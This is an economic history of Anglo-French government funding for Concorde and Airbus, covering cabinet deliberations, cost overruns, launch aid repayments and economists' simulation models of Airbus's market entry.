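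A year later Trend was more sceptical about the reasons for staying. The estimated development cost for both countries together had risen from £500 million to £550–600 million. He asked whether France would really go to court, and noted that continuing with Concorde had not softened French opposition to British membership of the Common Market. He took most seriously the objection that cancellation would damage the aircraft industry. He suggested asking independent experts to review the project, because he expected them either to avoid taking a position or to recommend stopping, which would give both governments a respectable excuse.

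The manufacturers had worrying forecasts of their own. In 1967 Peter Champion of the British Aircraft Corporation (BAC), which was building the British share of the airframe, predicted that Concorde would be heavier, later and more expensive than planned. His managing director told him to tear up the paper but later accepted the analysis. Champion predicted a weight of 400,000 pounds, and the aircraft weighed 405,000. This is his own account of a forecast that proved accurate, but it suggests that the problems were easier to foresee than official estimates implied.

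In January 1968 the cabinet again considered cancelling. France had just vetoed Britain's second application to the Common Market, and the government badly needed savings after devaluing the pound. Ministers heard that cancelling would save about £200 million, but that Britain would owe its own firms £50 million and might owe France as much as £200 million in damages. If they waited until the spring or early summer of 1969, they would spend another £100 million but might then be able to withdraw without paying damages. The table uses these figures to show what each choice would have cost from then on.

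| Choice in January 1968 | Further cost to Britain |
|---|---|
| Cancel at once and pay no damages | £50 million |
| Continue until 1969, then cancel without damages | £150 million |
| Finish the project | About £200 million |
| Cancel at once and pay full damages | £250 million |

If p is the probability of having to pay full damages, the expected cost of cancelling at once is 50 + 200p, in millions of pounds. This is less than the cost of finishing if p is below 75 per cent, and less than the cost of waiting if p is below 50 per cent. The Attorney-General, Sir Elwyn Jones, said there were no legal grounds for leaving and advised against it, which suggests that he thought p was high. Given his advice, waiting made financial sense even for a minister who did not care about honour and ignored the money already spent.

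Some ministers still wanted to leave because they expected costs to keep rising and wanted the savings immediately. Any damages would probably not be due for three years. Other ministers objected that saving now and paying damages later amounted to forcing France to lend Britain money. British diplomats also warned that four of the five Common Market countries other than France would probably react badly.

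Tony Benn, the Minister of Technology, proposed a compromise. Britain would ask France to agree to continue the project beyond mid-1969 only if airlines had placed a minimum number of firm orders. If France refused, that might help Britain in court. The cabinet told Benn to work out the conditions, and later that year he and Chamant agreed on terms that in effect defined what would count as a fundamental change of circumstances.

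In March 1969 the Attorney-General saw a fifty-fifty chance that Britain would face "unacceptable costs" if it withdrew without France, according to *Concorde’s first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019), an article on the UK government's history blog. This advice was clearly more favourable to withdrawal than that of 1968, although Francis Spufford's essay in the London Review of Books claims that the law officers always gave the same advice. If the odds had been similar in January 1968, cancelling at once would have looked cheaper than finishing the aircraft.

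Benn advised the cabinet to put off the decision until the end of 1969. He pointed out that 16,000 people were working on Concorde, half of them in Bristol, where he was an MP. The cabinet agreed to wait and to slow spending on development. By then, jobs had become a prominent argument, although Michell remembered them as generally less important than relations with Europe and technological leadership.

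Sir Philip Jones said that ministers reviewed Concorde every three to six months between 1964 and 1974 and would have withdrawn if they could. He recalled that the British expected to sell 50 aircraft at most, while the French were still talking of 150 or 200. With forecasts so far apart, the two governments could hardly agree that the market for Concorde had failed.

### How the governments settled on 16 aircraft

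The Conservatives returned to power in 1970, and in 1971 the United States abandoned its own supersonic airliner. Competition with the Americans had helped persuade ministers to back Concorde in 1962, and Owen notes that it led to some hasty decisions later. But it can't explain why Britain and France kept spending after the Americans dropped out. In April 1972 the two countries confirmed production of 16 aircraft, and in December the British government raised its production loan from £125 million to £350 million. Britain joined the Common Market in January 1973, so it no longer needed Concorde to help it join, although ministers may still have wanted to appear committed to Europe.

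Pan American and another American airline, TWA, gave up their options that same month. By early 1974 a joint committee of British and French officials had concluded that the market had virtually disappeared and that Concorde was commercially unviable, and agreed that this was a fundamental change of circumstances. Ken Binning, who ran the project for the British government, recalled that the Conservatives had decided to cancel if the French would agree, but the party lost the election of February 1974.

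Nick Gardner, who was responsible for Concorde's development cost estimates from 1964 to 1974, said that no economic appraisal had ever shown any chance of recovering the development cost. Christopher Benjamin, who had also worked on the cost estimates, wondered whether Britain's constant reviews had done harm, since a government that had pressed ahead might have offered Concorde to airlines before they committed themselves to Boeing's 747. This seems doubtful, given what Gardner said about the appraisals.

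Benn was now Industry Secretary and again responsible for Concorde. He published the officials' figures for five options, ranging from immediate cancellation to building 60 aircraft by the end of 1981. A study organised mainly by British Airways came out at the same time and showed that demand would be very small. Benn was a firm supporter of Concorde, and jobs in his constituency depended on it, so it is not obvious why he published figures that supported stopping the project. He may have hoped that an open debate would prompt Concorde's supporters to speak up.

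The unions put pressure on Benn. Brian Trubshaw, the chief British test pilot, remembered him addressing a mass meeting of 10,000 to 15,000 workers at the factory near Bristol. Someone passed Benn a note reminding him that his job depended on the workers and theirs on him. Henri Perrier, a French engineer on the flight-test programme, thought that more than 90 per cent of French people opposed cancellation, though he gave no source for the figure. He recalled support from across the political spectrum, including from the Communist Party, which he said was in favour because the Soviet Union was developing a similar aircraft.

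Pompidou, by then president, died in April, and Perrier thought talks between the governments had probably stopped until the summer. In July Wilson met the new president, Giscard d'Estaing, in Paris. According to Binning, they took 15 minutes to agree that they could not honourably cancel and that the 16 aircraft should go ahead. Wilson told the Commons they had made no further commitment.

The treaty is a weaker explanation for this decision than for the earlier ones. The two governments could have ended the project together without damages, and their officials had already agreed that Concorde no longer had a market. Binning recalled that officials still thought France would probably sue if Britain left alone, but that does not explain why France would not agree to stop. The British records are least helpful on this question. Public opinion may have been one reason. Another, Benjamin and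 Spufford suggest, is that France was using Concorde to build up its aircraft industry, especially around Toulouse. The compromise gave both countries' factories some more work and limited how much the governments would have to spend.

Even after Concorde entered service, neither country could easily withdraw alone. Spufford writes that in the spring of 1981 French representatives hinted for the first time that they might be willing to end the project. Britain began to compare the costs of cancelling immediately, winding down gradually and continuing indefinitely, but in October French officials objected to immediate cancellation. If the hint was indeed the first, it came 15 years after Trend had suspected that the French wanted to stop.

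### Why Britain left Airbus in 1969

In April 1969, a month after deciding to wait on Concorde, the Labour government withdrew from Airbus. Jenkins had proposed a large short-haul airliner to France in February 1965, weeks after he failed to cancel Concorde. Lynch and Johnman's *Technological Non-Co-operation* uses British and French archives to trace how the government lost interest.

A government inquiry into the aircraft industry, chaired by Lord Plowden, had recommended that Britain support only commercially sound ventures, and ministers were determined not to repeat Concorde. In autumn 1966 the manufacturers forecast a world market of 460 to 660 aircraft, more than half of it in the United States. They still wanted governments to cover the launch costs, subsidise production and bear any commercial risk. Aviation officials did not believe that the partners would sell the 300 aircraft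 needed to break even.

The Foreign Office wanted Britain to stay in Airbus because Wilson had just announced that he would seek membership of the Common Market, and he hoped British technology would help win over the French. But in January 1967 de Gaulle told him that countries could co-operate on technology without belonging to the Common Market. Lynch and Johnman argue that this removed what was probably the most important political reason for Airbus, which now had to be justified on commercial and technological grounds.

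Britain and France also disagreed about the engine. The French preferred one from the American firm Pratt & Whitney, which Boeing had already chosen for the 747. France's engine-maker, Snecma, would have spent 371 million francs on its share of that engine, compared with 649 million for a Rolls-Royce one. Rolls-Royce hoped to supply the engines for a similar airliner that Lockheed was planning, and feared that a European choice of Pratt & Whitney would hurt its chances. BAC, meanwhile, wanted to build its own new airliner.

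Several British officials thought that Concorde had crowded out Airbus. Sir Philip Jones said that ministers had considered cancelling Concorde and joining Airbus instead, and Michell described Airbus as a casualty of Concorde. McEnery, who had handled aircraft projects at the British embassy in Bonn, thought it mattered more that the government had to choose between funding Hawker Siddeley's part in Airbus and the RB211, Rolls-Royce's new engine for Lockheed, and chose the engine. He was proud of the deal under which West German money kept Hawker Siddeley in the programme and Britain, in return, agreed to count some of the later Airbus sales towards what Germany owed it for stationing British troops there.

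The contrast between Airbus and Concorde suggests that the Concorde treaty mattered. The British government had doubts about both aircraft and worried about its standing in Europe in both cases, but only leaving Concorde put it at risk of having to pay damages. Airbus was the easier of the two to give up when the government needed to save money. The treaty wasn't the only difference, though. Britain had already spent large sums on Concorde, and Rolls-Royce had another potential customer if Airbus failed.

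Lynch and Johnman quote a 1983 French study that called the withdrawal one of the stupidest industrial decisions any British government had ever made. This judgement relies heavily on hindsight. By the end of the 1970s Airbus had delivered far fewer than 300 aircraft, so for the first ten years the officials who doubted it would sell that many were not obviously wrong. The witnesses at the 1998 seminar also knew how both programmes had turned out, which may have made the choice between them seem clearer than it was in 1969.

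### The Treasury and the A320

When Airbus proposed the A320 in 1981, Britain was again a partner, and its officials had become more cautious about expensive technology. *When Missions Fail* (2023), an Oxford working paper, argues that the British civil service learned from the failure of its high-technology projects and cut them back sharply in the 1970s. One reason was that ministers had begun to receive advice from across government, which weakened the departments that championed such projects. Michell saw a similar change in aviation, recalling that governments put a lot of effort into independent sales forecasts before agreeing to launch aid for Airbus in the 1980s. With Concorde, Britain and France did not set up a working group to study commercial prospects seriously until 1969, seven years after signing the treaty.

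Keith Hayward describes the argument over the A320 in The Aviation Historian. In 1982 Treasury officials expected it to be the latest in a long line of taxpayer-funded airliners to fail. The government had also begun to privatise British Aerospace. The Treasury argued that the company was healthy enough to raise its own money, and that a private firm should be independent of the state. Margaret Thatcher, the Prime Minister, needed convincing that the aircraft would not be another Concorde.

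The Treasury had noticed that British Aerospace was in no hurry to apply for launch aid and took this as a sign that the company might fund its own part. The trade department replied that it was "a cast-iron certainty" that the company would not want to take part without launch aid, and probably a lot of it. Both departments were guessing what the company would do, and it had a strong incentive to let the government think it needed help.

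Airbus launched the A320 in March 1984, and Britain provided launch aid, part of it repayable whether or not the aircraft sold. The Treasury's resistance may help explain those stricter terms. The A320 has since sold more than 11,300 aircraft, and Hayward says it alone would repay all of Britain's public investment in civil aircraft since 1945. Its success proved the Treasury wrong about the aircraft, but doesn't show whether British Aerospace needed the money, because the government never made the company choose between paying for its share and giving it up.

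## Public accounts of money paid and returned

The A320 was a good investment for British taxpayers by most accounts, and Concorde was a terrible one. The public evidence is more detailed for Concorde, because ministers answered dozens of parliamentary questions about what it cost. For Airbus, they mostly published totals and kept the terms for each aircraft secret.

### Concorde's development cost

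In 1962 officials expected Concorde's development to cost Britain and France a total of £150 million to £170 million at 1962 prices. Popular accounts often give the original estimate as £70 million, but that is much closer to Britain's half, which Amery put at £75 million to £85 million. Comparing £70 million with the final bill for both countries makes the overrun look more than twice as bad as it was.

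In July 1974 an MP asked for estimates he could compare fairly, and a minister gave the figures both as originally quoted and at constant prices (Hansard, 1974).

| Date of estimate | As quoted (£ million) | At 1962 prices (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 150–170 | 150–170 |
| 1964 | 275 | 250 |
| January 1970 | 730 | 478 |
| October 1970 | 825 | 523 |
| December 1973 | 1,065 | 575 |

By the end of 1973 the estimate was more than six times the original in cash, but about three and a half times after adjusting for inflation. On these figures, rising prices account for just over half of the cash increase. According to an account from San José State University, only a third of the increase came from inflation, another third from extra development work and a fifth from errors in the first estimates. The two calculations may treat the 1967 devaluation of the pound differently. Even on the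 minister's figures, the work cost over £400 million more than planned, at 1962 prices.

Much of this came from redesign. As the airframe grew heavier, it needed more powerful engines, and Owen says the manufacturers redesigned both several times. The Concorde programme was also meant to share its engine costs with the TSR-2 bomber, but had to bear them alone after the British government cancelled the bomber in April 1965. Testing was expensive too. Concorde flew about 5,500 hours of tests, compared with fewer than 1,500 for the Boeing 747.

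The manufacturers' final development cost was £1,126 million, of which British firms spent £574 million and French firms £552 million, according to Hansard (1982). British government research establishments spent another £77 million. These sums are not adjusted for inflation.

The final cost was only about 6 per cent above the estimate of December 1973, despite very high inflation in between. In March 1975 Benn told the Commons that the estimate had fallen by nearly £40 million in real terms over the previous year. But the two governments had already spent £853 million by then (Hansard, 1975), so the estimates became reliable only after most of the money was gone.

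Development cost the most, but governments also paid for production and for supporting the aircraft in service. By the end of 1980 Concorde had cost the British public £849 million net of the manufacturers' receipts in the prices of the time, or £2,007 million at 1979 prices (Hansard, 1981). Owen's later figure of about £880 million is also in the prices of the time, and the difference is probably the cost of support after 1980.

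Owen puts the total for both countries at over £1,700 million, and mentions a participant's quip that Concorde was the first airliner to exceed its original estimate by about 1,000 per cent. That percentage compares a forecast for development alone, at 1962 prices, with a total that includes production, support and some twenty years of inflation. Britain's other airliners offer a fairer comparison. An answer in Hansard lists launch aid of about £105 million for 18 other civil aircraft since 1950, including the VC10, the Trident and the BAC 1-11. Concorde's development cost Britain about six times as much as all 18 together, although inflation exaggerates the gap because many of them were older.

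### Forecast and actual sales

The forecasts ministers heard in 1962 and the 74 options airlines had taken by 1967 turned out to mean little. Sir George Edwards, the head of BAC, called the options "phoney orders", according to Owen.

Edwards was much more optimistic about the long run, predicting in December 1971 that airlines could well need 1,500 Concordes and improved versions by the end of the century, according to a reader's letter in FlightGlobal. The United States had already abandoned its own supersonic airliner, which would have left the whole market to Concorde. Only 14 aircraft entered airline service, less than a tenth of Amery's minimum of 150 and less than a fifth of the number under option.

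The final development cost comes to about £80 million for each of the 14 aircraft, compared with the nearly £1 million each that officials had expected with sales of 170. Inflation explains some of the difference, but most of it comes from dividing a much larger total among so few aircraft.

The governments lost money on production as well. In October 1975 a minister said that British Airways and Air France were paying about £7 million less for each aircraft than the average cost of building one (Hansard, 1975). More sales at that price would have reduced the loss only if later aircraft had cost much less to build. By March 1980 Britain had committed a net £282 million to production and support (Hansard, 1980).

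### The Public Accounts Committee

The House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee, which examines how departments spend public money, investigated Concorde in the 1972–73 session. Its acting chairman, Edmund Dell, presented the findings in a debate that December, reported in Hansard (1973). The committee took the government's decision to build the aircraft as given and examined how officials had managed the cost.

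Dell's figures show how hard it was to judge how close the project was to completion. At the end of 1972 the governments had spent £702 million of an expected £970 million, which left £268 million to spend. Six months later they had spent another £28 million, but the estimate had risen to £1,065 million, which left £335 million. In 1969 officials expected the aircraft to be certified as airworthy in four years, but by 1973 they thought it would take another two.

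Officials told the committee that they had little control over the work. Once engineers in both countries agreed that a change was essential, the government could either pay for it or stop the whole project. Even in 1973, the firms would accept fixed prices for at most perhaps half the work. In 1968 the government had introduced contracts that rewarded firms for keeping costs down, but these achieved little because nobody could estimate the cost of individual parts accurately enough to set a sensible target.

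The committee thought that even on the most favourable sales forecasts, the government would recover only a small proportion of the development cost. It also warned of large losses on production. The terms limited the manufacturers' risks but not the government's, so the firms could profit while taxpayers lost money. A demand for more sales therefore put very little pressure on the firms to make the aircraft profitable.

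Sir Richard Thompson told the same debate that the committee was astonished to find that no one appeared to have made a serious estimate of the market. The committee tried and failed to find out how many aircraft the partners needed to sell. The 1962 cabinet papers did contain a sales forecast, so the situation was not as bad as it sounds. The witnesses may not have known about the forecast, or may not have considered it serious.

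The committee saw much more of the evidence than it could publish. For example, the government would not reveal the levy it hoped to collect on each Concorde, because airlines might use the information to bargain for a lower price. Dell found this unconvincing because airlines could not buy a supersonic airliner from anyone else in the West, and they cared about the price, running costs and performance, which the sellers had to tell them anyway. The committee warned in its report that "commercial confidentiality must not become an excuse" for hiding facts the public needed.

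### How British Airways made a profit

Concorde also lost money for the airlines at first. British Airways lost £30.5 million on it between January 1976 and March 1979, according to another answer in Hansard (1980). For most of that period, the airline's costs included depreciation, an annual charge that spreads the purchase price of an aircraft over its working life.

In February 1979 the government removed that charge. A review had found that Concorde was earning more than it cost to run, but not enough to cover depreciation or pay the government a return on its capital. Ministers let British Airways treat its Concordes and their spare parts as fully paid for, and cancelled £160 million of the capital the government had put into the airline (Hansard, 1979). In return, the government would take 80 per cent of any future operating surplus, leaving British Airways 20 per cent as an incentive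 to run the aircraft economically. Ministers expected the surpluses to rise substantially over the aircraft's life (further answer in Hansard, 1979).

Concorde made a small surplus, although Owen writes that none appeared. Hansard (1984) records that by January 1984 the government had received £7.2 million as its share of the airline's estimated surpluses up to March 1984. If this share was exactly 80 per cent, the aircraft had made £9 million in five years, or £1.8 million a year. If British Airways had instead kept the £160 million on its books and depreciated it evenly over 15 years, depreciation would have been nearly £11 million a year, and the same flights would have lost about £9 million a year.

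British Airways paid another £9.3 million for the government's stock of spare parts, bringing the total to £16.5 million. In exchange, the government gave up its 80 per cent share of future surpluses. From April 1984 the airline took over Britain's share of the cost of supporting Concorde in service, including the manufacturers' work (Hansard, 1984).

The government had reason to accept this bargain. Its share of the surpluses had averaged less than £1.5 million a year, while officials had forecast that support would cost it £6.8 million in 1984–85, at 1981 prices, according to Hansard (1982). It now looks like a poor bargain for taxpayers. Owen, writing when Concorde was still flying, says that it was making an operating profit at premium fares. British Airways was privatised in 1987, so the later profits went to private shareholders.

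British Airways earned more from Concorde passengers than it spent on running and supporting the aircraft, but this was not a profit for the programme as a whole. The airline did not have to recover the development cost, and the government had written off the purchase price. In 1986 a minister confirmed that revenue from Concorde flights had made no direct contribution to the development cost (Hansard, 1986). A joint AI project could report a similar profit if partner states paid for its data centres and model training, and it counted only the cost of serving customers.

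Air France needed more help than British Airways. In 1983 the French government was paying all the depreciation and finance costs of the airline's Concordes and 90 per cent of their operating losses, according to Australian Aviation's *Yesteryear* (1993). British ministers could say they paid British Airways no operating subsidy, but until 1984 they were still paying for some of the work that kept its Concordes flying.

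### Henderson's estimate of the loss

The best-known attempt to calculate Concorde's total cost to Britain is by David Henderson, who had been chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation in the 1960s. In his 1977 article "Two British Errors", he estimated the losses from Concorde and from the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), a British design for nuclear power stations. He used cost-benefit analysis, which compares what the country gave up for a project with what it gained.

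Henderson put the combined loss on Concorde and Britain's AGR nuclear reactors at £4.4 billion at 1975 prices, or about £33 billion at 2023 prices, according to *When Missions Fail*. This was 12 to 13 times what all British universities spent on research and development. His upper estimate for the reactors was £2.1 billion, according to Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*. If he used that figure in the total, Concorde's share was about £2.3 billion.

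This is much more than the government spent. The £2,007 million in the official accounts is at 1979 prices, and British prices rose by at least half between 1975 and 1979, so the government spent no more than about £1.3 billion at 1975 prices.

Interest probably explains most of the difference. In cost-benefit analysis, a pound spent in 1965 counts for more than a pound spent in 1975, even after inflation, because the country could have invested it in something else for ten years. The discount rate, r, is the annual return that the analyst assumes the country could have earned. The loss in 1975 is then:

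Loss = Σ (cost in year t − benefit in year t) × (1 + r)^(1975 − t)

To see how much the rate matters, suppose Britain spent £1.25 billion, at 1975 prices, in equal amounts each year from 1963 to 1975 and got nothing back.

| Discount rate after inflation | Loss at 1975 (£ billion) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 |
| 3.5% | 1.55 |
| 5% | 1.70 |
| 10% | 2.36 |

For most of the 1970s the Treasury told departments to use a discount rate of 10 per cent, which gives a result very close to the figure implied for Concorde. Henderson's estimate is therefore consistent with a rate of about 10 per cent, though different assumptions about costs and benefits could produce the same total at a lower rate. In 2003 the Treasury adopted 3.5 per cent, which would make the loss in this example about a third smaller. Economists have argued over the right rate for more than half a century (Spackman, 2011, *Government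 discounting controversies*). The choice of rate changes the size of Concorde's loss, but no reasonable rate could turn it into a gain, because so little money came back.

Henderson's figures also depend on what he thought Britain would have done otherwise. Soft Machines criticises his assumption that Britain could have built American-designed reactors instead, at a price that implied about £800 million for a station like Sizewell B. Sizewell B eventually cost £2 billion, with both figures at 1987 prices. The Concorde estimate is less open to this objection because the alternative was not to build it, but it still depends on the assumption that the engineers would have found equally useful work elsewhere.

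### Receipts from launch aid

Launch aid did much better than this. The minister Alan Johnson told the Commons in February 2001 that the British government had awarded £999 million of it and received £915 million between the financial years 1990–91 and 1999–2000 (Hansard 2001).

The £84 million difference between the £999 million advanced and the £915 million received does not show whether the scheme made or lost money. Levies arrive years after the advance, so much of the £915 million must have come from projects that the government had funded before 1990, and most of the £999 million would not be due for repayment until after 2000. The receipts would be a good return if the government had lent £500 million for those earlier projects, but a poor one if it had lent £1.5 billion. The totals also add together pounds from different years and include engines as well as Airbus wings.

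Calculating a rate of return requires the date and size of every payment on each project, details that Johnson said were commercially confidential. He said the government expected "a substantial real rate of return" on all the launch aid of the previous ten years, but this was a forecast by the department that had awarded the money.

### What is known about the A320

More is known about the A320, for which the government promised £250 million. According to what The Spectator (1988) called the best evidence on the secret terms, British Aerospace would pay nothing on the first 75 aircraft apart from the fixed £50 million. The levy would then rise steeply to £1 million an aircraft until the firm had delivered 600 sets of wings, and drop to £250,000 after that.

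If this is right, the government would receive at most £575 million by the 600th aircraft, more than twice what it had lent. How good a return that was depends on how long the money took to come back. If the average pound came back eight years after the government paid it out, the return would be about 11 per cent a year, or nearly 7 per cent after inflation of 4 per cent. If it took 12 years, the return after the same inflation would be only about 3 per cent a year.

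Unlike with Concorde, the choice of discount rate can change whether the loan was worthwhile. At the Treasury's later rate of 3.5 per cent, the loan would be worthwhile if the money came back in eight years but would fall just short if it took 12. At the older rate of 10 per cent, it would not be worthwhile in either case. Payments after the 600th aircraft would improve these results, perhaps by a lot, since the A320 has sold thousands more. But many of those payments would come decades after the loan, so a high discount rate would make them count for little.

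The repayments seem to have gone well. Aviation Week's *Royal(ties) Treatment* reported that British Aerospace had repaid about 80 per cent of the money, plus interest, and would owe royalties once it had repaid the rest. In the 2001 debate the Conservative MP Gerald Howarth said the firm had finished repaying the launch aid, with interest, by December 1999. Johnson said money was still coming in. Howarth was praising his own party's decision to fund the aircraft, but the minister he was arguing with did not dispute his claim about the repayment.

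### The A380

The A380 shows how launch aid can fail. Airbus stopped making it in 2021 after delivering 251 aircraft, far fewer than planned. Germany had lent €942 million towards its development. When Airbus announced in early 2019 that production would end, it had repaid only about a third of the loan. More than €600 million was outstanding, and Airbus would owe levies on very few further deliveries. Britain had promised £530 million for the same aircraft.

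A government that funds several aircraft can still make money overall if one success like the A320 pays for a failure like the A380. Taxpayers can't check whether this has happened if they see only the combined receipts. Ministers have a better case for secrecy with Airbus than they had with Concorde. Dell could point out that Concorde had no Western rival, whereas Boeing could have used the levy on an Airbus aircraft to judge how far Airbus could afford to cut its price. That reason is much weaker once an aircraft is out of production.

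## Economic models of Airbus's entry

Public accounts show what governments got back from the aircraft they funded, but not how much Airbus saved the airlines or cost Boeing. Estimating those amounts requires knowing what airliners would have cost if Airbus had never existed. Nobody can observe this, and there is no second world market in large airliners to use as a comparison.

Economists have estimated the effects of Airbus's entry by simulating the aircraft market without it. They write equations for how manufacturers compete, choose values that reproduce the prices and market shares of a real year, and then remove Airbus. *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1988) does this for the A300. *Entry into the market for large transport aircraft* (Klepper, 1990) and *European Industrial Policy* (Neven and Seabright, 1995) also use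 simulations of this kind. *Industrial Policy in the Transport Aircraft Industry* (Klepper, 1994) covers Airbus's whole range and examines the effects of a government subsidy on each sale.

### How the models work

Baldwin and Krugman treat the A300 and the Boeing 767 as the same product, sold by two firms. Each firm decides how many aircraft to build, taking the other's plans as given, and the price settles at the level where airlines will buy them all. Economists call this Cournot competition. It simplifies the real market, where manufacturers bargain with each airline over price, finance and spare parts.

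Production costs follow the learning curve, which in its general form is:

c = h × K^(−g)

Here c is the cost of the Kth aircraft, h is the cost of the first, and g measures how fast the firm learns. Baldwin and Krugman set g at 0.2, based on an industry survey, so each doubling of output cuts the cost by about 13 per cent, less than the usual 20 per cent. If the first aircraft costs $100 million, the second costs $87 million, the fourth $76 million and the hundredth about $40 million.

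Klepper also sets g at 0.2 but describes this as a 20 per cent fall in cost for each doubling of output, which would require a g of about 0.32. At that rate, the hundredth aircraft would cost only $23 million. The choice of g matters because faster learning makes it more wasteful to divide the market between two firms.

Each aircraft a firm builds also makes its later ones cheaper, so it may be worth selling the early ones at a loss. The model allows for this by subtracting the future savings from the current cost, which gives an effective cost. The price is then:

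price = effective cost ÷ (1 − s/E)

In this equation, s is the firm's market share and E is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. In Baldwin and Krugman's main case, E is 2. A monopolist, with a share of 1, charges twice its effective cost, while a firm with 60 per cent of the market charges about 1.43 times its own. If their effective costs are the same, the monopolist's price is 40 per cent higher. In this model, customers gain from Airbus mostly through the smaller markup.

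Finally, Baldwin and Krugman explain why Airbus would enter a market that a private firm would avoid by treating the European governments as shareholders willing to accept less than the 5 per cent return assumed for Boeing. They describe the government loans as repayable only if Airbus made a profit, whereas launch aid contracts mostly tied repayment to deliveries. Their subsidy figure is therefore an estimate of the A300's losses rather than a record of what governments paid.

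### The A300 against the Boeing 767

In the model, both firms have a development cost of $1.5 billion. Airbus pays in 1974 but delivers nothing until 1979, a delay that roughly represents its slow early sales. Boeing enters in 1982, and both firms sell until 1998. Baldwin and Krugman chose the remaining values to match the market in 1984, when airlines bought 48 of these aircraft at about $50 million each and Airbus had 39.6 per cent of sales. The match required them to assume that Airbus's production costs were 17.2 per cent higher than Boeing's at the same output.

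In the simulation, Airbus sells 398 aircraft and Boeing sells 573. Without Airbus, Boeing sells 542, and its aircraft cost $69 million in 1984 instead of $50 million. The table shows the effect of Airbus's entry in millions of dollars, discounted to 1974 at 5 per cent a year.

| Region | Airlines and passengers | Taxpayers or manufacturer | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | +1,434 | −1,471 (taxpayers) | −37 |
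| United States | +2,298 | −5,277 (Boeing) | −2,979 |
| Rest of the world | +1,805 | none | +1,805 |

The first column measures the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they actually paid. The buyers are airlines, so passengers benefit only if airlines pass on the savings through lower fares. European taxpayers paid the whole subsidy, but almost three-quarters of the buyers' gains went to airlines outside Europe.

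Baldwin and Krugman called the A300 subsidy a "beggar-thy-neighbor and beggar-thyself policy", meaning that it harmed both the United States and Europe. This seems too strong for Europe, because a loss of $37 million on a subsidy of nearly $1.5 billion is close to breaking even, and small changes to the assumptions turn the loss into a gain.

### Whether Europe gained

| Assumption | Net effect on Europe ($ billion) |
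|---|---|
| Main case, discount rate of 3% | +0.6 |
| Main case, discount rate of 5% | −0.04 |
| Main case, discount rate of 10% | −0.9 |
| Airlines would not have waited for the 767 (5%) | +1.0 |
| Demand less sensitive to price, E = 1.57 (5%) | about +1.7 |
| Demand more sensitive to price, E = 2.5 (5%) | about −1 |

The discount rate matters because the main cost came in 1974 and the benefits arrived between 1979 and 1998.

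The main case also assumes that, without Airbus, airlines that bought A300s between 1979 and 1981 would have waited until the 767 became available in 1982 and bought from Boeing. If they had gone without instead, Airbus's early arrival would have been worth much more to them. Baldwin and Krugman thought it unlikely that having the aircraft three years earlier would have mattered so much. The result for the United States in this alternative case is also unclear, because their text reports an American loss of about $0.5 billion, while the figures in their table imply a gain of about $0.8 billion.

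The results depend most on how sensitive airlines are to price. When they are less sensitive, a monopolist can charge them more. At a demand elasticity of 1.57, it would charge 2.75 times its effective cost, compared with 1.67 times at 2.5. Airlines therefore gain more from a second seller when demand is less elastic, and Airbus also loses less money.

Baldwin and Krugman had no direct estimate of this number. They estimated how passengers respond to fares, assumed that aircraft made up a fifth of the cost of flying, and arrived at 0.57 for aircraft in general. They then added between 1 and 2 for airlines switching to other types of aircraft, a range they admitted was a guess. They ruled out lower totals because the A300 would have looked worth building without government support, and higher ones because Boeing would have lost money on the 767. The model can't test whether the A300 needed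 a subsidy, because they excluded the values at which it did not.

Two economists published comments alongside the chapter. Richard Harris objected that Baldwin and Krugman had inferred the subsidy from the model instead of measuring it separately. He also thought people outside the United States would find it odd to assume that Boeing had no subsidy, given its military work. Catherine Mann pointed out that McDonnell Douglas might have built a rival to the 767 if Airbus had not. She also thought the chapter should have counted the benefits to Europe of having more high-technology industry, which could have made the A300 a better investment than it appears in the chapter.

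### The whole Airbus range

Airbus officials claimed that the firm would become profitable once it could offer airlines a full range of aircraft. Klepper tested this by simulating sales of narrow-body, medium-range wide-body and long-range aircraft from 1987 to 2006. He assumed that Airbus and Boeing were equally efficient and differed only in how much experience they had. By 1987 Boeing had built 1,070 aircraft in the narrow-body group and Airbus had built none. In the simulation, one more narrow-body aircraft therefore costs Airbus $23.7 million to build and Boeing $18.9 million. Airbus's late start could explain its higher costs even if it was as efficient as Boeing.

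Klepper's results did not support the officials' claim. In the model, Airbus earns $11.9 billion between 1987 and 2006, which does not make up for $14.7 billion of earlier losses. Boeing makes $45.4 billion over the whole period.

Klepper then compared this outcome with a Boeing monopoly and with a market split equally between two experienced American firms. The table shows how Airbus's entry changes the results, in billions of 1986 dollars.

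| Group | Compared with a Boeing monopoly | Compared with two American firms |
|---|---|---|
| European airlines and passengers | +10.5 | −0.9 |
| Airbus, before subsidies | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| North American airlines and passengers | +12.6 | −1.4 |
| American manufacturers | −107.6 | +12.0 |
| Airlines and passengers elsewhere | +13.6 | −1.0 |
| World total | −73.6 | +5.9 |

Europe gains $7.7 billion if the alternative to Airbus was a monopoly and loses $3.7 billion if it was two American firms. The table omits taxpayers because a subsidy moves money from them to Airbus and leaves Europe's total unchanged. But if the subsidies came to $20 billion, the highest American estimate Klepper cites, Europeans would lose roughly $10 billion as taxpayers and customers combined, while Airbus would make a large net gain.

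The large world loss in the first comparison comes from the learning curve. A monopolist builds more aircraft than either of two competing firms would, so its costs fall further. In Klepper's simulation, these lower costs offset much of the monopolist's higher markup, and prices without Airbus are only 3 to 16 per cent higher. But Boeing would have kept most of the savings as profit, so the monopoly is better for the world only if a dollar of Boeing's profit counts as much as a dollar saved by an airline.

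In the second comparison, Airbus replaces a stronger competitor. Customers do slightly worse with a high-cost newcomer than with a second experienced firm, and Boeing earns more. A state-backed entrant can weaken competition if it replaces a good private rival.

Without Airbus, a Boeing monopoly in wide-body aircraft seems more likely than continued competition. Lockheed had left the market, and McDonnell Douglas had almost stopped making the DC-10. Baldwin and Krugman blame both firms' losses on building such similar aircraft for a market too small for both, so the firms might not have recovered even without Airbus. The outcome for narrow-body aircraft is harder to judge because McDonnell Douglas was still selling substantial numbers of its MD-80.

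Klepper had to make some awkward assumptions too. He thought the true elasticity of demand for aircraft was probably below 1, but his model worked only with a higher value. He also had to choose a rate of profit arbitrarily, although the relative effects stayed much the same when he varied it between 5.2 and 7 per cent.

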